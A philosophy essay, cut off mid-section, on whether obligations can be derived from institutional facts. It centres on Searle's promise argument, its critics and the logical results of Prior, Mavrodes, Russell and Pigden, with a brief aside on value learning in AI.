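# Can obligations be derived from institutions and social practices?

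## The question and the terms it needs

The is–ought problem is the question of whether statements about what is the case can ever establish what someone ought to do. Some of its best-known examples involve promises, offices, debts and the rules of games, because in these cases people routinely move from one kind of statement to the other without noticing. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), the American philosopher John Searle gives the example of Jones saying to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Anyone who hears this will conclude that Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars. Searle used the example to argue that this step needs no moral premise. Many philosophers think he was wrong, but they disagree about where his argument fails.

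"Jones uttered those words" is a descriptive statement, which means it describes what is the case. A typist could transcribe the words without having any opinion on whether people should pay their debts. "Jones ought to pay" is a normative statement, and anyone who accepts it takes a stand on what Jones should do with his money. Either the first statement entails the second, or the listener adds a premise without noticing, perhaps "people ought to keep their promises". Philosophers use the term "bridge principle" for a premise that links descriptive statements to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. Much of the argument over Jones is about whether the inference needs a bridge principle, and what sort of truth that principle would be.

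The line between descriptive and normative statements is less clear than two examples make it look. "Jones promised", for instance, is hard to classify as either. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, point out that anyone who believes in a gap between the two needs to give some grounds for telling them apart.

### Hume's observation

The problem takes its usual form from one paragraph by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, at the end of the first section of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argues in that section that reason alone does not show us the difference between virtue and vice. Just before the paragraph, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. He says the reader will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. The reader can find the vice only by looking inward and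 finding a feeling of disapproval.

Hume writes that in every system of morality he has met, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or remarking on human affairs. Then the verbs suddenly change, and Hume finds "no proposition that is not connected with an ought, or an ought not". Readers hardly notice the change, but he thinks it matters a great deal. Because an "ought" expresses a new relation, he argues, the author should explain both the relation and how it can be deduced from others that are entirely different from it, which to Hume "seems altogether inconceivable".

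Hume's passage on "is" and "ought" is milder than its reputation. He writes "seems" and asks for a reason, without claiming to have proved that the derivation is impossible. His conclusion is also narrower than the slogan taken from it. He thinks that attention to the change from "is" to "ought" would overturn the common systems of morality and show that the distinction between vice and virtue does not rest merely on relations between objects and is not perceived by reason. In the next section of the *Treatise*, he argues that we feel moral distinctions more than we judge them.

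Interpreters have long disputed what Hume meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* remarks that few passages in his work have caused more controversy. On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, he is stating a rule of inference: no set of purely factual premises entails an ethical or other evaluative conclusion. R. M. Hare, who accepted the rule, called it "Hume's Law". Some interpreters go further and take Hume to deny that moral judgements state facts at all. Others give the paragraph a narrower reading, on which he is excluding only strict demonstration. That would leave room for good probable arguments with moral conclusions. Still others think he is describing how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice. Magnus and Mandle cite Rachel Cohon for this last view, that our basic grasp of vice and virtue does not come from inference.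 A person who already had the ideas could then reason from facts to particular moral verdicts, and interpreters who hold this view observe that Hume often does so himself.

Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, keeps the logical reading but narrows it. A moral truth that reason could demonstrate would have to be either self-evident or deducible from something self-evident. Hume believed he had already ruled out self-evident moral truths, apart from trivial ones. That left the possibility of deducing morals from something else, such as a proof of God's existence, and Pigden takes the paragraph as Hume's attempt to rule this out. On this reading, Hume is making a purely logical point, that a conclusion cannot contain matter the premises lack, which shows nothing special about the nature of morality.

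Because the historical question is so tangled, Magnus and Mandle drop Hume's name and use "the gap thesis" for the claim that entirely descriptive premises cannot legitimately yield a normative conclusion. The example of Jones's promise challenges this thesis, whether or not Hume held it.

### The grocer's bill

In *On Brute Facts*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) applies Hume's observation to a debt. She has ordered a quarter of potatoes, and the grocer has delivered them and sent a bill. She might tell him, in Hume's manner, that truth belongs either to relations of ideas, such as twenty shillings making a pound, or to matters of fact, such as the delivery. She might add that her owing him money is neither, so he must not jump from an "is" to an "owes".

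Anscombe argues that her owing the grocer money consists in the order, the delivery and the bill, in the context of our institutions, and not in any further fact. The statement "I owe the grocer" depends on the institution of buying and selling to be the kind of statement it is, but it does not describe that institution, just as "I gave someone a shilling" does not describe the currency.

A follower of Hume may answer that "owes" must then add something non-factual to the order, the delivery and the bill. Anscombe replies that the same reasoning would apply to "supplied". Suppose the grocer leaves the potatoes at her house but has arranged for a stranger to take them away soon afterwards. He has not supplied her with potatoes, although he did everything that usually counts as supplying them. So "supplied" also means more than bringing the potatoes and leaving them there, yet nobody wants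 to conclude that it is not a factual word.

Anscombe proposes a series of layers instead of a single line between facts and values. Carting potatoes to her house and leaving them there is a "brute" fact relative to supplying her with potatoes. Supplying her is in turn brute relative to her owing money for them, and the debt is brute relative to whether she is solvent. Rachael Wiseman (2020), in *Anscombe on Brute Facts and Human Affairs*, stresses that a fact is brute relative to some description of human affairs.

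The lower facts do not guarantee the higher description. The transaction with the grocer might have been a scene in an amateur film, in which case she owes nothing, even if she later eats the potatoes. No one could list all such exceptions in advance, because for every special context one can imagine a further one that changes its meaning again. Anscombe claims that in normal circumstances the lower facts are all the justification the higher description needs. Not every misfortune makes circumstances abnormal in her sense. If she suddenly loses all her goods and goes to prison, she cannot pay, but she still owes the grocer.

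The example shows only that she has a debt. It does not settle whether "she owes him the money" already amounts to "she ought to pay him", or in what sense of "ought".

### Rules that make a move possible

Searle adopted the word "brute" and made its meaning absolute. In *Constitutive Rules*, he holds that brute facts can exist without any institution, while institutional facts need one already in place. It is a brute fact that Jones made certain sounds, but an institutional fact that he made a promise or that a certain piece of paper is money. The argument about Jones needs this absolute sense because the question is whether an obligation can be derived from facts that involve no institution.

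On Searle's account, institutions are systems of constitutive rules, which make possible the behaviour they govern. The standard example is chess, in which moving the king two squares towards a rook and placing the rook on the king's other side counts as castling. Without the rules, a person could still move the pieces that way but would not be castling, because there would be no such thing as castling. As Adriana Placani sets out the distinction, constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C", whereas regulative rules typically have the form "Do X" or "If C, do X" and apply to conduct that exists independently of them. A rule that spectators at a tournament must keep quiet is regulative, because people can talk or keep quiet whether or not the rule exists.

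John Rawls and H. L. A. Hart had drawn versions of this distinction before Searle, who admitted in 1969 that he did not find it easy to clarify. Joseph Raz has challenged it outright, but it still helps frame the dispute about Jones. If promising is like castling, then uttering certain words in suitable circumstances counts as promising because a group of people share an attitude, called collective acceptance, that keeps the rule in force among them. The hard part is explaining how a promise could also change what Jones ought to do, as it is supposed to, whereas castling changes where the pieces stand.

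### Ought by the rules, and ought without qualification

Games have oughts too. In Pigden's example, when Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece. Pigden adds that Anand ought to do so *according to the rules of chess*. A practice-relative ought of this kind is what the rules of some practice require of a person, whether or not those rules deserve anyone's obedience. Someone who doesn't care about chess can still state it. If the hall catches fire, the rules of chess still require Anand to answer the check, even though he should run.

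A moral ought has no such tag. It applies to someone whether or not any practice requires the act, and whether or not the person accepts a practice that does. For example, Anand should not leave a child behind in the burning hall, and declining to play would not release him from that obligation.

With promises, it is hard to distinguish a report of what a practice requires from a claim about what someone ought to do, because the same sentence can express either. Searle discusses an imaginary anthropologist who studies the Anglo-Saxons and reports, "According to them he ought to pay Smith five dollars." This doesn't commit the anthropologist to the view that the man ought to pay. When Smith asks for his money, he presumably means something more than the anthropologist does. One of the main points in dispute is whether Searle's argument supports Smith's claim or only the anthropologist's report.

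Most of the oughts in this debate are also pro tanto, meaning that they have real weight but other obligations can outweigh them. Jones is taking Smith the five dollars he owes him when he meets someone who needs exactly that sum to get to a hospital. Jones should probably hand it over, but he still owes Smith the money and should explain himself and pay later. Searle insists that a weightier consideration can defeat an obligation without showing that there never was one. Two of Magnus and Mandle's cases show the difference between an obligation that never arose and one that is outweighed. If Jones and Smith were acting in a play, no obligation arose. If Smith would spend the money on atrocities, Jones ought not to pay, all things considered, but he may still have made a real promise that gave him some obligation to pay.

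### Validity, ground and knowledge

A person who doubts that Jones's words oblige him may be asking whether the conclusion follows from the premise, what makes the obligation exist, or how anyone could know of it. Discussions of Hume often shift between these questions without notice, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

Validity concerns sentences and what follows from them, and there is more than one standard for it. Pigden's example, "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife", is not valid by its form, but the premise guarantees the conclusion because "no bachelor has a wife" is analytic, or true by virtue of meaning alone. Other inferences are looser. Magnus and Mandle imagine someone who says that we ought to go on a picnic because the weather is gorgeous. We can add the premise that nice weather is a pro tanto reason to have a picnic and get a strict deduction,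 or we can let the inference stand without it, as scientists do when they go beyond their observations. Magnus and Mandle regard this choice as practical.

The question of ground is what makes Jones obligated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this from the question of knowledge in its account of Hume's predecessors. Samuel Clarke grounded moral obligation in reason, Samuel Pufendorf in the will of God, and Shaftesbury and Hutcheson in human nature. For promises in particular, the possible grounds include the practice of promising, Jones's decision to bind himself, and the trust he invited. Hume, who agreed with Shaftesbury and Hutcheson about moral obligation in general, thought that people had together invented the rules of promising.

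Different writers of that period held that people discover right and wrong by reason, revelation, conscience or a moral sense. None of these is obviously what *makes* anything right or wrong. Suppose Smith's sister is an excellent judge of such matters and tells us that Jones ought to pay. We now have good grounds for believing it, but her saying so is not why Jones owes the money.

Anscombe's grocer example shows that a fact can ground an obligation, in its context, without a statement of the fact entailing a statement of the obligation. Her debt consists in the order, the delivery and the bill, but a description of those three events does not entail that she owes anything, since they might all have happened for a film. The rival readings of Hume divide along similar lines. Hare reads Hume as making a claim about validity, while Cohon reads him as making one about how we come to recognise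 morality at all. A valid inference from "is" to "ought" would refute the claim Hare attributes to Hume but would not affect the one Cohon attributes to him.

### From sounds to a machine's values

Searle observes that one could start lower than Jones's words, with nothing but a string of speech sounds. Taken from there, and carried on to a use that people now want to make of such facts, the whole inference looks like this:

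1. Jones produced a certain sequence of sounds.
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. According to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones has a pro tanto moral obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. A machine that has learned from records of such dealings ought to treat promises as binding.

Getting from the sounds to the promise requires facts about English, the circumstances, and what a group of people accepts. Getting from the promise to a duty within the practice may require only the meaning of the word "promise", or it may require more. Promising then raises a further problem that chess does not, because people say that Jones is doing wrong if he keeps the money, but they don't say that of a chess player who leaves a casual game.

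The last step belongs to value learning, which is any method by which an AI system infers what to pursue or avoid from human behaviour, judgements or texts. Its data are descriptive records of what people said, did and later wrote about one another. Some of these people kept their promises, some broke them, and some kept promises they should never have made. The system's builders have to decide which people it should learn from, and it is an open question whether the builders could make that choice from the records.

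## Searle's derivation of a duty from a promise

Searle's 1964 argument goes in five lines from a report of the words Jones spoke to the conclusion that he ought to pay. Searle offers it as a counterexample to the gap thesis, so he needed a first line that defenders of the thesis would accept as purely descriptive and a last line they would accept as evaluative. He claims that the connection between each line and the next is more than contingent, not that it is always strict entailment. He adds that anyone who wants strict entailment can get it by adding premises that contain no evaluation and no moral principle.

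### The five lines and the premises between them

The argument has twelve lines when it includes the added premises that Teo Grünberg lists in *An Analysis of John R. Searle's How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*.

| Line | Statement | Searle's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." | Empirical |
| 1a | In conditions C, anyone who utters those words makes that promise. | A fact about English usage |
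| 1b | Conditions C obtain. | Empirical |
| 2 | Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars. | Follows from 1, 1a and 1b |
| 2a | To promise something is to undertake an obligation to do it. | Tautology |
| 3 | Jones undertook an obligation to pay Smith. | Follows from 2 and 2a |
| 3a | Other things are equal. | Not necessarily evaluative |
| 3b | Other things being equal, anyone who has undertaken an obligation has it. | Tautology |
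| 4 | Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith. | Follows from 3, 3a and 3b |
| 4a | Other things are equal. | Not necessarily evaluative |
| 4b | Other things being equal, people ought to do what they have an obligation to do. | Tautology |
| 5 | Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars. | Evaluative; follows from 4, 4a and 4b |

Searle uses "tautology" for what most philosophers would call an "analytic truth". Grünberg agrees that the conclusion follows from these premises, so the argument's success depends on whether Searle classifies them correctly.

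Conditions C are the conditions under which saying the words counts as making a promise. Jones and Smith must both be conscious, speak English and be in each other's presence. Jones must be serious and know what he is doing, which rules out hypnosis, drugs, jokes and acting in a play. Searle admits that the list is imprecise because the concept of a promise is too, but he thinks that whether each condition holds is a plain empirical matter.

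Searle defends the premise that promising is undertaking an obligation (2a) by comparing promises with statements of intention. If Jones only tells Smith that he intends to pay on Friday, Smith may expect the money just as confidently as if Jones had promised it. Searle holds that the difference is the commitment Jones takes on by promising, so the hearer's expectations alone cannot explain promising. Grünberg accepts premise 2a and compares it to a truth about banknotes. Other things being equal, having a five-dollar note entails that one can exchange it for goods. The note is just a rectangle of paper with green ink on it, but having such a piece of paper does not entail this.

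The clause "other things are equal" appears twice because it has to exclude two different situations. If Smith releases Jones from the promise, Jones undertook an obligation but no longer has it. If Jones has a prior obligation that takes precedence, he still has his obligation to Smith but ought not to fulfil it.

Both clauses look like hidden moral judgements. Searle replies that it is enough that no one can in fact give a reason against paying, and that no one has to prove that such a reason could never come up. If someone does give one, we will usually have to evaluate it. But often nobody does, and then "he promised" settles the question without any evaluation. As a fallback, Searle moves the clause into the conclusion, which becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars." He thinks this is still evaluative and would refute the thesis just as well.

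Searle also insists that the "ought" in the last line is categorical, meaning that it does not depend on what Jones wants. This alone does not make it a moral "ought", since what the rules of chess require of Anand does not depend on what he wants either.

### Questions inside the institution and questions about it

One of the three objections Searle raises to his own argument is that conditions C must contain a hidden evaluative premise, because otherwise no evaluative conclusion could follow. He answers that this assumes the gap he is disputing, between descriptive and evaluative statements, and that the critic has to identify the premise. The critic may then claim that "promise" is itself an evaluative word. Searle thinks this would be disastrous for the critic. It is an objective fact that Jones uttered certain words and that those words mean what they do. If these facts and conditions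 C entail that he promised, and "he promised" is evaluative, then the argument has already crossed the gap at line 2.

Another objection is that the argument relies on a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle says he doesn't know whether the principle is moral, but he is sure it is a tautology, because it follows from two other tautologies, that promises create obligations and that people ought to fulfil their obligations.

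Searle thinks so many philosophers have failed to see this mainly because they confuse two questions. "Ought we to have an institution of promising?" is a question about the institution, and someone could sensibly answer no. "Ought one to keep one's promises?" is a question within it, and Searle calls it "as empty as the question 'Are triangles three-sided?'" because anyone who recognises something as a promise has already granted that, other things being equal, the promiser ought to keep it. He also thinks philosophers mistake a promise that other considerations override for one that never created an obligation, and that some of them treat "I promise" as a description of the speaker's state of mind, which makes it hard to see how saying it could oblige anyone.

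The distinction between the two questions is the strongest part of Searle's case. It lets him grant that people may criticise, reform or even abolish promising, while maintaining that Jones, who made a promise, owes Smith the money. Similarly, a footballer can be offside even if he thinks the offside rule is foolish.

The remaining objection is that the lines from 2 onwards only report, as the imaginary anthropologist does, that Jones did what English speakers *call* promising and that *according to them* he ought to pay. Searle replies that one can construct such an argument, but that this shows nothing about his own, in which he uses the words literally. Jeremiah Joven Joaquin, in *John Searle and the is-ought problem*, finds this reply inconclusive, and he seems to be right. Searle has shown that he did not intend his lines as reports, but the critic wanted to know whether the facts about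 Jones and the English language support anything more than a report.

### What Searle changed in 1969

Searle revised the argument for *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, the last chapter of his book *Speech Acts* (1969). As Alison Jaggar notes, he added replies to many of the objections critics had made, and he now had a theory of language to support the argument.

Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, summarises the new version with the example of Tom, who promises to give Mary five dollars. The loose list of conditions C gives way to the conditions that Searle's theory of speech acts lays down for making a promise. It is an empirical assumption that Tom's utterance meets them. Three analytic statements then do the rest:

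- Whoever promises at a given time to do something undertakes, at that time, an obligation to do it.
- Whoever undertakes an obligation at a given time has it at that time.
- Whoever has an obligation to do something ought, *as regards that obligation*, to do it.

These changes allow Searle to leave out "other things are equal". Even if Mary releases Tom tomorrow, he had the obligation at the moment he promised. Tom may also have a better, perhaps urgent, use for the money, but as regards his obligation to Mary, he still ought to give it to her.

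This change weakens the conclusion. In 1964 Searle wrote that Jones "ought to pay up, period", but the ought in the new last line is only pro tanto. The phrase "as regards that obligation" also leaves open whether the obligation comes from morality or only from the rules of promising. Frank Hindriks (2012), in *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument*, points out that Searle by then described the obligation as institutional rather than moral. This affects how one should read much of the criticism of Searle.

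### Flew on using the word "promise"

Searle had challenged his critics to find the hidden evaluation. In *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, the British philosopher Antony Flew (1964) locates it in the step from the utterance to the promise. He agrees that one can describe conditions C neutrally, but says that Searle introduces an evaluation when he states without reservation that Jones *promised*, because anyone who uses the word that way accepts the institution of promising.

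Flew compares "promise" with words such as "infidel", "apostate" and "kulak", the Soviet label for supposedly rich peasants. The conditions for using each word may be entirely factual. A historian can agree that a peasant met all the officials' conditions for being called a "kulak", and still put the word in quotation marks because she rejects the hostility it expresses. Flew sees no logical obstacle to treating "promise" the same way, and saying that Jones did what people who accept the institution call promising. This would be odd, but only because it is perverse not to accept an institution that any tolerable social life needs.

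This gives Flew an answer to Searle's claim that if "promise" is evaluative, the step from "is" to "ought" simply comes earlier, at line 2. The facts about what English speakers mean by "promise" support only a detached report, and the speaker has to add a commitment of her own to use the word without reservation. Flew also sees no problem in the fact that "promise" mixes description and evaluation. He cites Karl Popper, who holds that people have to draw the distinction between facts and norms and insist on it, often against habit. For Popper, most people's agreement with "Thou shalt not steal" is a sociological fact, but the norm itself is not a fact.

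Flew also thinks that "one ought to keep one's promises" is ambiguous. If a speaker would withdraw the word "promise" wherever there is no obligation, the principle is a tautology. If she applies the word to everyone who meets certain factual conditions and holds that they all ought to act accordingly, the principle is substantive. Flew thinks that anyone who insists that meeting the factual conditions *necessarily* creates the obligation seems to be equivocating between these two uses of "promise". Searle needs both uses, since he derives the promise from the facts and then the obligation from the meaning of "promise".

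Grünberg reaches a similar result by asking what sort of statement 1a is. If it describes English usage, as Searle says, it means only that English speakers call such an utterance a promise, and only the anthropologist's report follows. It can't be an empirical generalisation like "all ravens are black" either, because nobody can observe the promising separately from the uttering to check that they go together. If 1a is analytic, like the later premises, then it is true by meaning alone that anyone who utters the words in conditions C ought, other things being equal, to pay. Grünberg finds this ridiculous, because it would turn a moral fault into a grammatical mistake. He concludes that 1a is evaluative, if it is a statement at all.

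The remark about grammar is too quick. If that long sentence were analytic, a person who *denied* it would be misusing words, but Jones can keep the money without denying it, and can even admit that he ought to pay. Grünberg's better argument is that people who reject the sentence need not be misusing the word "ought". Someone who considers the whole institution of promising a fraud may understand the word as well as anyone else.

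The best reply to Flew and Grünberg is that people often use institutional words without approving of the institution. Someone who thinks chess is a waste of time can say that Carlsen castled without putting "castled" in quotation marks. Under the rules, making a certain move is castling, not just something players call castling. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, treat such "constitutive" connections as central to Searle's view, and they deny that his argument was the disaster some have taken it for.

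Hindriks develops this reply for promises. On his reconstruction, Jones's utterance is a promise because a group accepts the rule that makes it one, and people can accept a rule without endorsing it. His example is Al Gore, who said in December 2000 that he strongly disagreed with the Supreme Court's decision on the presidential election but accepted it. Whether a group accepts a rule is a factual question that an outsider can answer without joining the group. Hindriks thinks Searle already seemed aware of this in 1969.

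This reply defends the step from the words to the promise, but it limits what Searle can derive from the promise. If "Jones promised" is as neutral as "Carlsen castled", then the resulting obligation is an obligation under the accepted rules. The woman who despises chess can say that Anand ought to answer the check without advising him to. Flew's objection applies again once someone like Smith wants the last line to express what Jones really ought to do. Hare likewise held that only a person who subscribes to the rules of promising can draw that conclusion.

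Other critics share Flew's doubts about line 2 without disputing the lines after it. Sikora (1975), for example, agrees that a promise entails at least a pro tanto obligation but denies that purely factual grounds can establish that someone has promised.

### Whether other things are equal

In *How Not to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), James Thomson and Judith Jarvis Thomson attack the later steps of the argument, from undertaking an obligation to being under it, and from being under it to the conclusion that one ought to fulfill it. They argue that the clause "other things are equal" contains a moral premise.

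Searle is open to this criticism because he explains the clause in two ways. In one place he writes that the obligation holds unless we are actually prepared to give a reason against it. In another he requires that no such reason *can* be given. Suppose Smith plans to spend the five dollars on poison for his neighbour, and nobody else knows. No one is prepared to give a reason against paying him, so other things are equal on the weaker reading, yet it hardly follows that Jones ought to pay. On the stronger reading, there must be no good reason against paying, whether or not anyone knows of it. The conclusion then follows, but anyone who asserts that there is no such reason is judging what Jones has reason to do.

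Searle can avoid the difficulty by using his fallback or the 1969 version, since neither requires him to assert that other things *are* equal. He can accept that Smith's plan gives Jones an excellent reason to keep the money, and claim only that the promise counts in favour of paying.

But the 1969 version has awkward results of its own. Joaquin imagines someone who promises to eat a friend. In 1964 Searle could have appealed to his "other things being equal" clause, but the 1969 version has no such clause, so the man has an obligation to eat his friend and, as regards that obligation, ought to do it. This is tolerable if "obligation" refers only to what the rules of promising require, since rules can require terrible things. It is much harder to believe that the man has a genuine moral reason to eat his friend, which the friend's interest in staying alive merely outweighs.

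### The wallet nobody lost

Tsohatzidis separates Searle's claim that statements about promises are descriptive while statements about obligations are evaluative from Searle's claim that statements about promises entail statements about obligations. Tsohatzidis rejects both claims, whereas he says most critics dispute only the first and in effect grant the second.

Tsohatzidis bases his objection to the classification on a theory of institutions that Searle developed long after the original argument, according to which every institutional fact involves rights or obligations. Searle also holds that facts about language are institutional, because a string of sounds is a sentence only in a community that accepts it as one. It follows that "Tom uttered the sentence 'I hereby promise to give Mary five dollars'" reports a fact that involves rights or obligations. Searle counts every statement of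 such a fact as evaluative, so by his own standards he has derived one evaluative statement from another. Tsohatzidis also concludes that whether a statement is descriptive, unlike how many syllables a word has, depends on the theory one brings to it.

Searle could reply by starting from the speech sounds, since Tsohatzidis agrees that making sounds is not in itself an institutional fact. The remaining premises could then be that speakers in Tom's community accept those sounds as a certain sentence and accept the utterance of that sentence as a promise. An observer could report the sounds and these attitudes without taking a stand on what Tom should do. But to go further, Searle would need the principle that an institutional status exists when a group accepts that it does. Hindriks considers this principle a conceptual truth and identifies it as the one on which the whole argument depends.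 So Tsohatzidis's objection does not refute a version that starts from sounds, but that version relies heavily on the claim that acceptance can create institutional statuses.

The objection to the entailment does not depend on a theory of institutions. In one example, Tom mistakes Tsohatzidis for someone else and tells him, "I hereby promise to find your lost wallet." Tsohatzidis never had a wallet. He can say without contradiction that Tom promised to find his lost wallet but that there never was one, whereas he would contradict himself if he said that Tom *ought* to find his lost wallet but that there never was one. So Tom has made a promise but has no obligation to keep it. The same is true if Tom hears the story of Othello, mistakes it for news, and promises to protect Desdemona.

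Tsohatzidis argues that these cases arise because "Tom ought to find the wallet" can be true only if the wallet exists, while "Tom promised to find the wallet" can be true even if it does not. He suspects that a staggering number of promises have created no obligation for this reason.

Searle usually says of cases where a person should not do what he promised that an obligation exists but something else overrides it. That answer does not apply to the wallet case, because no obligation ever existed. Tsohatzidis also rejects the reply that Tom did not really promise. He can tell Tom, "The promise you just made cannot be fulfilled," which would make no sense if there were no promise. Likewise, an assertion that the King of Germany is under arrest is still an assertion, although Germany has no king.

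The 1964 version supports a better reply. Searle wrote there that the obligation holds unless we have some reason to suppose it void. Since the wallet doesn't exist, we have an excellent reason to suppose Tom's obligation void from the start. Searle dropped this clause in 1969, but he could restore its protection by adding a premise that the people and things mentioned in the promise exist. This premise is descriptive, and it is true in the case of Jones, since Smith and five-dollar bills exist. Searle set out to produce a single counterexample to the gap thesis, and the wallet case does not show that the case of Jones fails as one.

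Searle does lose the simple claim that every promise creates an obligation by definition. He needs a qualified version, and, as with Anscombe's debt to the grocer, it is hard to know when the qualifications would be complete. Tsohatzidis ends by giving up strict deduction in favour of inferences that further information can defeat. He thinks philosophers should try to explain why people readily infer that someone ought to do something when he has promised to do it, but not when he has only expressed a wish to do it.

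### The "ought" in the last line

Most of Searle's argument holds if its last line means only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising. The step from the words to the promise holds if the relevant group accepts the rule and Jones meets the conditions, and a neutral observer can establish both. The step from the promise to the obligation holds once Searle has excluded promises like Tom's, and the 1969 wording accounts for releases and conflicts. The step from "obligation" to "ought" is close to trivial, because both words refer to what the same rules require. Joaquin worries that this last step relies on an evaluative premise, that people ought to do what they have an obligation to do. The premise is not evaluative on Hindriks's criterion, because an analytic sentence does not count as normative even if it contains the word "ought".

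If the last line expresses a moral ought, the same premise is no longer analytic. It now means that people morally ought to do what the rules of an accepted institution require, at least when nothing outweighs this. Someone could deny that, perhaps with the rules of a blood feud in mind, without misunderstanding any of the words. If "obligation" is instead moral from the beginning, the last step is trivial again, but the premise that whoever promises undertakes an obligation becomes controversial. Flew would then ask how facts about English usage could establish that Jones had made a promise in this stronger sense.

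Searle did not claim to have derived a moral ought. In *The Varieties of Normativity*, Leo Zaibert and Barry Smith quote him as saying that he means "ought" and not "morally ought". They consider this a humble sense of the word, far from the one that has occupied moral philosophers, and conclude that the derivation is irrelevant to ethics. Searle himself saw a connection to ethics. Philosophers had argued that no ethical statement follows from facts because ethical statements are evaluative, and no evaluative statement follows from facts. If he is right about Jones, the second premise is false, and anyone who still believes in a gap between facts and morality needs another argument for it. Such a gap could still exist, because deriving what Jones ought to do under the rules of promising leaves open whether he has any moral obligation to follow them.

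## What logic rules out and what it leaves open

Several logicians have proved versions of the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". These theorems do not by themselves refute Searle's argument, because they cover only what follows by logic, and Searle also relies on what words such as "promise" and "obligation" mean.

### Logic with and without definitions

Pigden replaces the non-logical words in "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" to show that the argument is not valid by its form. "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form, but its premise is true and its conclusion false. Adding the analytic bridge principle "No bachelor has a wife" makes the argument about Fritz valid whatever its non-logical words mean.

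Pigden uses the example to separate two versions of the gap thesis. Logical Autonomy is the claim that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises by logic alone. Semantic Autonomy is the stronger claim that none follows even with analytic bridge principles. Refuting Logical Autonomy also refutes Semantic Autonomy, because a conclusion that follows by logic alone still follows when we add premises. But Semantic Autonomy could be false while Logical Autonomy is true. Logic alone never leads from "bachelor" to "no wife", but logic and a definition together do, and the same might be true of "promised" and "ought". Pigden complains that philosophers in the 1960s used "tautology" and "entails" so loosely that Searle never asked which version he was attacking.

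### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior attacked Logical Autonomy itself in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960). According to Magnus and Mandle, he credited his best-known example to T. H. Mott. Let P be "Tea-drinking is common in England" and let N be "All New Zealanders ought to be shot". Both of these inferences are valid in ordinary logic:

- Disjunction introduction: P ⊨ P ∨ N
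- Disjunctive syllogism: P ∨ N, ¬P ⊨ N

Suppose P and "not P" are plainly descriptive and N is plainly normative. If "P or N" is normative, disjunction introduction leads from a descriptive premise, P, to a normative conclusion, "P or N". If "P or N" is descriptive, disjunctive syllogism leads from two descriptive premises, "P or N" and "not P", to a normative conclusion, N. So however we classify "P or N", one of these valid inferences has only descriptive premises and a normative conclusion. Drawing the line between descriptive and normative somewhere else does not help, since any normative sentence could take the place of N.

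A defender of the gap could put "P or N" in a third class of mixed statements. Lloyd Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), objects that this abandons the original thesis that nobody can deduce an ethical conclusion from non-ethical premises of any kind.

Relevance logicians, who require the premises of a valid argument to bear on its conclusion, have another way out, because many of them reject disjunctive syllogism. Humberstone blocks it with a variant that does not use that rule. He assumes that the negation of a descriptive statement is always descriptive, and then argues as follows:

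1. "P or N" follows from P, so it must be descriptive if nothing is to cross the gap.
2. Its negation, ¬(P ∨ N), is then descriptive too.
3. That negation entails ¬N, so ¬N must be descriptive.
4. The negation of ¬N must then be descriptive, but it entails N, which is normative.

Prior's two inferences can't both have true premises, since disjunction introduction requires that tea-drinking be common in England and disjunctive syllogism requires that it not be. Toomas Karmo used this fact to defend the gap in 1988. On his account, "P or N" is non-ethical in a world where tea-drinking is common, because it is true there whatever morality requires. It is ethical in a world where tea-drinking is rare, because its truth there depends on what morality requires. No valid argument with true, non-ethical premises then has an ethical conclusion. But this also means that nobody can classify the sentence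 without knowing whether tea-drinking is common. Gillian Russell, whose own theorem comes later in this section, rejects Karmo's approach for that reason, since she thinks that whether a sentence is normative should depend on its meaning.

### "Ought" implies "can"

George Mavrodes published a different counterexample in 1964. Many philosophers accept that if someone ought to do something, then he can do it. With O for "it ought to be the case that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", the principle and its contrapositive are:

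- O*p* ⊨ ◇*p*
- ¬◇*p* ⊨ ¬O*p*

If Jones cannot pay Smith, then it is not the case that he ought to pay him. The premise looks like a plain fact about Jones's means, and the conclusion is that he has no obligation to pay. Anscombe's customer still owes the grocer after losing everything, which casts doubt on the principle that "owes" implies "can", but not on the principle that "ought" implies "can".

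Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), answers the possible objection that denying an obligation is not a normative claim, since it doesn't tell anyone to do anything. She points out that the same principle has consequences with no "not" in them. Substituting "not *p*" for *p* turns the contrapositive into "if *p* is necessary, then *p* is permissible", and a statement of what is permissible is surely normative. She also considers denying that the inference is valid, or that its premise is descriptive, but prefers to add an exception to the gap thesis.

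### Replacing the new words

Pigden proved his own repaired version of the thesis in 1989. It comes from a principle he also finds in Hume, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. Prior's disjunction introduction shows that this principle is false as it stands, because the conclusion mentions New Zealanders and the premise does not. But the inference would be valid whatever the conclusion said about them. "Tea-drinking is common in England" also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs.

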